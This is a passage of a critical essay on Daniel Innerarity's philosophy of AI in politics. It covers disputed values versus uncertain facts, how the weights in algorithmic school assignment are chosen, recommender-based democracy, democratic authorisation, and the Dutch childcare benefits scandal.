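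Open-ended research also differs from politics in how its results are judged. Experts can usually recognise a good answer to a research question, even if they could not have specified it in advance, so a machine could learn to produce such answers. But citizens who disagree about what their city is for may still disagree about whether a decision was good long after they have seen all its effects.

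### Uncertain facts and disputed values

Innerarity tends to use "uncertainty" for two situations that are better kept apart. In the first, nobody yet knows a fact, such as how many customers the shops will lose. Better machines reduce this uncertainty, and after the results of 2026 it would be rash to set a limit on how far they can reduce it. In the second, as with the reopening of schools in 2020, people can accept the same facts and still disagree. The parents of a child with asthma and the owner of a shop likely to fail can believe the same forecast of what closing the street would do, yet want different decisions. Metaculus can score a forecast against what happened, but there is no agreed answer against which to score the council's decision, and so none for a machine to predict.

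The two situations often overlap. Many opponents of closing the street object because they expect the shops to fail, and a forecast they trusted might change their minds. Better machines could therefore remove much political conflict, and might also prevent factual mistakes like Britain's in the first wave of covid. Innerarity accepts that evidence sometimes ends a controversy, but he treats this as the exception without showing how rare it is.

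If moral questions have correct answers, a sufficiently intelligent machine could perhaps find them. But citizens who disagree about morality would presumably also disagree about whether the machine had found the right answer, and they could not check it the way they can check an election forecast against the result. A machine might also predict how the residents would vote on the street, but even a very accurate prediction of that fact would not give a resident who expected to lose a reason to accept the outcome.

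Disagreement about values thus explains why neither an expert nor a machine can settle politics by knowing more. It also fits Innerarity's comparison between the two better than his remarks about cats and binary logic do. But it does not support his claim that a machine would decide worse. If the city has no agreed measure of the right decision, nobody, including the councillors, can show that the machine's choice is worse than the council's. To explain why the council should decide anyway, Innerarity has to rely on its popular authorisation, which he mentions only briefly in the article and which has nothing to do with what machines can do.

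## Who sets the aims? Algorithmic governance, 2024 to 2026

Innerarity mentioned popular authorisation only briefly in 2023, but it is central to what he wrote next. In *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica* ("Defence and criticism of algorithmic governance"), Innerarity (2024) grants that algorithms can do much of a government's work, and asks who decides their aims. He returned to the argument in a chapter of his prize-winning 2025 book.

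### The heirs of bureaucracy

Innerarity (2025) begins his argument in *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* ("A critical theory of artificial intelligence") by noting that governments were calculating long before they had computers. The historian Jon Agar traces the roots of the computer to public administration, and Thomas Hobbes, in the seventeenth century, described the state as an automaton. Bureaucrats adopted files and fixed procedures because societies had grown too large for anyone to survey, and to stop officials from deciding as they pleased. Innerarity reminds critics who find automated decisions inhuman that bureaucrats invented standard procedures to reduce the human element.

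He also thinks systems that learn from data make it harder than bureaucracy did to say who made a decision. A clerk applies a rule that somebody wrote, but these systems may rely on patterns that nobody wrote down. In the UOC interview, he adds that people could at least ask a bureaucrat for an explanation, even if they did not always get one.

According to Innerarity, one of the two promises made for algorithms is objectivity, meaning decisions free of prejudice and party interest. *Algoritmos, política y el problema de la transformación de la democracia* (Santibáñez Guerrero, 2024) describes an extreme case. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, in Tokyo, promising to obey an AI program without exception because nobody could bribe it. He came third with 4,013 votes. Innerarity objects that algorithms often reproduce a society's prejudices, as he had already argued about data,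 and that people trust automated results too easily and stop asking for reasons.

The other promise is attention to each person's wishes. A government could use sensors and digital traces to learn what individuals need from health care, transport or energy, in far more detail than it can from an election.

Innerarity thinks both promises are partly true. He accepts a list of six tasks for which AI is very useful to governments: allocating resources, analysing large data sets, making up for a shortage of experts, predicting scenarios, handling repetitive procedures, and summarising varied data. He also thinks algorithms can correct human biases and measure whether a policy worked.

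Besides solutionism, Innerarity's book criticises two other beliefs about technology. Technological neutralism is the belief that a technology is a mere tool whose effects depend on how people use it. Technological determinism is the belief that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. All three beliefs take choices out of politics. Solutionists skip the argument about aims, neutralists overlook the choices that designers have already made, and determinists think there is nothing left to choose. Innerarity gives the example of a transparent search engine that discriminates against no one. Nobody could fault its use on ethical grounds, but a private company would still control much of the public's access to information.

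In his report for UNESCO, Innerarity warns that a belief in AI's inevitable progress makes people complacent. Yet he told the UOC interviewer that algorithmic governance is "unstoppable". He probably meant that governments will use more algorithms whatever happens but can still choose how. A determinist could also say that the growing use of algorithms is inevitable.

### Choosing what to optimise

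To optimise is to find the option that scores highest on some measure, so somebody has to choose the measure first. Innerarity calls a question political, in the strict sense, if only a value judgement can settle it, and technical if it concerns how to reach a given aim with the available knowledge. He objects to what he calls the ideology of optimisation, though not to optimisation itself. By this he means the idea that carrying out an aim efficiently removes the need to discuss it, which he regards as a form of depoliticisation.

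His main example is the system that assigns pupils to schools in New York City. The city could try to give as many families as possible the school they want, or to give each school a balanced social mix. There are good reasons for both, and people who value both can still disagree about the right compromise.

An example with invented numbers shows where the disagreement enters. Suppose plan A scores 0.9 for satisfying parents' preferences and 0.4 for social mix, while plan B scores 0.7 and 0.8. The city gives preferences a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and social mix a weight of 1 − *w*. Plan A's total is then 0.9*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*), or 0.4 + 0.5*w*. Plan B's is 0.7*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*), or 0.8 − 0.1*w*. Plan A has the higher total only if *w* is greater than 2/3.

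| Weight on parents' preferences | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

A computer can calculate these totals for millions of possible plans, but the arithmetic can't determine what *w* should be. Someone also had to decide whether "social mix" refers to income, ethnicity or earlier grades. The totals also depend on the assumption that a gain in one score can make up for a loss in the other. If the city instead ruled that no plan may score below 0.5 on social mix, plan A would be excluded whatever the weight.

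New York has changed its aims while continuing to match pupils to schools by algorithm. In 2018, after public workshops, the city approved a plan under which the middle schools of one Brooklyn district stopped selecting pupils by grades and test scores. The schools instead gave priority for 52% of places to children who were poor, homeless or still learning English. Chile's government has also allocated school places by algorithm since 2017, and Santibáñez Guerrero notes that a law sets the criteria. This is roughly the division of labour Innerarity wants.

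Innerarity weakens his case by citing the mathematician John von Neumann's remark that we can build a device to do anything that can be done, but not one that tells us whether a thing can be done. He concludes that no computer can decide what is computable. That conclusion concerns the logical limits of computation and has no bearing on how much social mix matters. He also doesn't need to claim that algorithms are of little help in setting aims, since a machine's proposal for *w* would not bind anyone.

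### Could a machine learn what people want?

The city could usefully survey people to find *w*, but it would still have to decide how to combine their answers, and whether to ask only parents or everyone who pays for the schools. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five residents would put the weight on parents' preferences at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95. The average is 0.71, which selects plan A. But three of the five residents prefer plan B, so a majority vote selects plan B.

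The city could also skip the survey and infer *w* from what families do. Innerarity calls the general idea the democracy of recommendations. Amazon infers what customers want from what they click on and buy, and a government could treat citizens the same way. According to Innerarity, such a system replaces an explicit political will with the minimal, implicit will of a consumer, though it looks democratic because it suggests rather than commands. It also puts what people want above what they "want to want". For example, someone who watches short videos all evening may still vote for a law that limits such videos.

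In the UNESCO report, Innerarity adds that predictive systems are conservative because they assume the future will repeat the past. They can also influence the wishes they are supposed to detect. The legal scholar Hildebrandt, in *The issue of proxies and choice architectures*, points out that sellers pay for recommendations to increase sales or advertising revenue, so the software may favour lucrative preferences and help to create them. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) go further and argue that recommender systems lack a coherent moral justification, although defenders usually say these systems make people better off by satisfying their preferences.

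The school example suggests a simpler objection. A mother may want the city's schools to be mixed and still apply to the most selective one, because her own application will hardly change the mix but could matter a great deal to her son. Her behaviour under the present rules therefore doesn't show which rules she would choose. More data about her choices would not show this either, but a vote on the rules might.

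### What the advocates propose

Advocates of digital government are not always as naive as Innerarity suggests. He presents the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly as wanting to reduce the state to a supposedly neutral platform. In *Government as a Platform* (2011), O'Reilly complains that citizens treat government like a vending machine, putting in taxes, taking out services, and shaking it when it disappoints them. He wants governments to open their data and systems so that others can build on them, as companies did once the United States let civilians use its GPS satellites. He also recommends learning from the data people leave behind without meaning to take part, which is close to what Innerarity fears.

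But in a later essay, *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation* (2013), O'Reilly argues that laws should state a society's goals, rights and limits, and that software should adjust only the detailed rules to new data, much as a spam filter does. Innerarity could accept most of that. His best reply is that laws often state goals vaguely. If legislators ask only for "fair access to good schools", the engineers will choose *w*.

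In a 2018 talk, the physicist César Hidalgo went further and proposed giving each citizen a software agent that would predict how they would vote on every bill. The agent would be trained on information the citizen chose to give it, and the citizen could approve each vote or let the agent vote alone. He argued that nobody has time to study thousands of bills, so people now leave them all to a politician who also represents many thousands of others. In 2024 Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo tested part of the idea on policy proposals from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Language models predicted individuals' choices better than a rule that assumed each person backed every proposal from their side's candidate.

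The charge of treating citizens as consumers is weak against an agent trained on a person's stated political views. Innerarity makes a better argument in an interview with the journalist Silverio (2025), where he describes democracy as a space for reflecting on our decisions and on whether they are compatible with other people's. An agent on autopilot would vote as its owner would have voted before hearing the debate. Hidalgo could answer that most voters never hear the debate, and Innerarity admits that voters and politicians are often less explicit and reflective than his contrast with consumers requires.

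Innerarity's 2014 article on protest helps to identify another weakness in Hidalgo's proposal. Millions of agents would vote yes or no on finished bills without negotiating, so somebody would still have to write the bills and find a compromise between people who want different plans.

### Authority and results

Innerarity thinks citizens should set the aims. In *Governance of Algorithms*, Innerarity (2025) writes that the ultimate argument for democracy is "not epistemic, but decisional". He still believes democracies decide better than their rivals, but he now says their legitimacy comes from the citizens' power to decide, however well or badly they use it. In 2020 he had given input and output legitimacy more equal weight.

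He defends this with what he calls the inevitability of deciding. After all the calculations, somebody has to make a choice that no overwhelming reason dictates. That is true, but a king could make that choice, so the argument supports democracy only with the further premise that nobody's claim to choose the aims counts for more than anyone else's. Innerarity comes close to stating this premise when he writes that democracy guarantees all citizens an equal freedom to take part in decisions. The premise deserves more space than he gives it because, unlike his remarks about what machines can do, it would hold even if a machine decided brilliantly.

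Innerarity's argument from authorisation also allows more algorithmic governance than he seems to expect. He says it can be democratic only if the people have expressly authorised its aims and procedures in a political act. If Matsuda had won in Tama, the voters would have done something very like that. Innerarity could still object that citizens must be able to supervise algorithmic decisions, and that a mayor who obeys a program he cannot explain gives them little to supervise. But voters could have removed Matsuda at the next election, so this objection applies only to badly supervised machines.

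Innerarity concedes that results matter in practice. He told the UOC interviewer he had been surprised to meet educated democrats who were starting to find the Chinese model "not so bad after all". He said that if democracies cannot deal with climate change and inequality, they will become powerless against people willing to give up everything else for results.

This is consistent with his view of legitimacy if he separates a government's right to rule from the support it enjoys. A parliament that fails to build enough housing keeps its authority to pass housing laws, even if voters lose patience with parliaments altogether. But if authority survived any result at all, citizens would have no grounds to question the legitimacy of a properly enacted law that ruined innocent people.

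### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Innerarity cites such a case from the Netherlands to show that machines lack common sense. In his version, the system rejected an application from migrants who had made a mistake. But most of the victims had already received childcare benefit when the tax authority demanded it back, often tens of thousands of euros.

An algorithm did play a part. From 2013 the authority used a program that scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the program's indicators unlawfully included whether an applicant was a Dutch national. Amnesty International reported a year later that the officials who checked these cases were not told why the score was high, which supports Innerarity's worry about opacity.

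Other families suffered because of decisions that human investigators made without the program. In 2017 the National Ombudsman described how officials who suspected a childminding agency had stopped the benefits of 232 families, and criticised their treatment as disproportionately harsh.

The law made matters worse. As the tax authority read it, parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the whole year's benefit, even if only a small amount was missing. The Council of State, the highest administrative court in such cases, upheld this reading until October 2019. An official who saw that a mother had misunderstood a form would therefore have had little room to help her. The parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule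 of law. The government resigned the following month.

The case shows a limit to popular authorisation. Citizens had set the aim through their representatives, since an elected parliament had passed the law and politicians had called for a hard line on fraud, but the result was still an injustice. Innerarity can reply that a democracy has to keep its aims open to challenge, and that journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament did eventually force a change. But that change took years, and many of the families were too poor or too frightened to fight. They needed rights that a court would enforce against the majority's policy, which popular authorisation alone does not provide.

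### His remedies

In the introduction to his book, Innerarity rejects the six-month pause in AI development that scientists and business people requested in 2023. He doubts that states or companies would comply, and he expects that some would carry on in secret. He also considers codes of ethics too weak, since they tell people to use a technology well without examining the power it creates. He recalls a British law of 1865 that required someone with a red flag to walk ahead of every car. Safer cars and better rules later made the flag unnecessary, and he hopes that people will learn to control AI in a similar way, without drastically slowing it.

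Innerarity makes his most practical recommendations in the UNESCO report. He calls for independent oversight that starts before a system goes into use, because large companies can easily pay fines and the damage is not always reversible. He also wants audits of algorithms, decisions that people can understand and contest, and parliamentary committees that keep AI rules up to date, and he argues that data should count as a public good.

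Most of this is sensible, but little of it is specific. Innerarity does not say which decisions a government should never automate, who would appoint the auditors, or what should happen when an audit finds problems. The most concrete tools in the report are UNESCO's own, including an ethical impact assessment, an independent AI ethics officer and a way for people to appeal. The book offers no more practical guidance. In it, Innerarity writes that philosophers ask what transparency means rather than provide solutions for it, and Urteaga (2026), in an admiring review, agrees that the book raises more questions than it answers.

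A more specific list might draw on the school and benefits cases. A city could publish the weight it gives to parents' preferences, have an elected body vote on it, and review it every few years. A benefits office could tell both the official and the family why a program had flagged the family's file, and the law could let the official forgive an honest mistake. Innerarity told the UOC interviewer that he wants explicit human intervention, even political intervention, throughout the life of an AI system. The Dutch system had plenty of human intervention, but the people involved lacked the information or the discretion to put things right.

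His comments since the book have not clarified the conditions for delegation. In the April 2025 interview he attacked what he calls post-democratic technosolutionism, naming Elon Musk and Peter Thiel as people who think democratic procedures cannot solve the world's great problems. Silverio then asked whether it would be desirable for artificial intelligence to take political decisions, leaving aside whether it was possible. Innerarity answered the question of possibility instead, repeating his 2023 argument that humans do better than machines when a problem is not well structured. His 2024 article supports a better answer, that it would depend on whether citizens had chosen the aims and could still change them.
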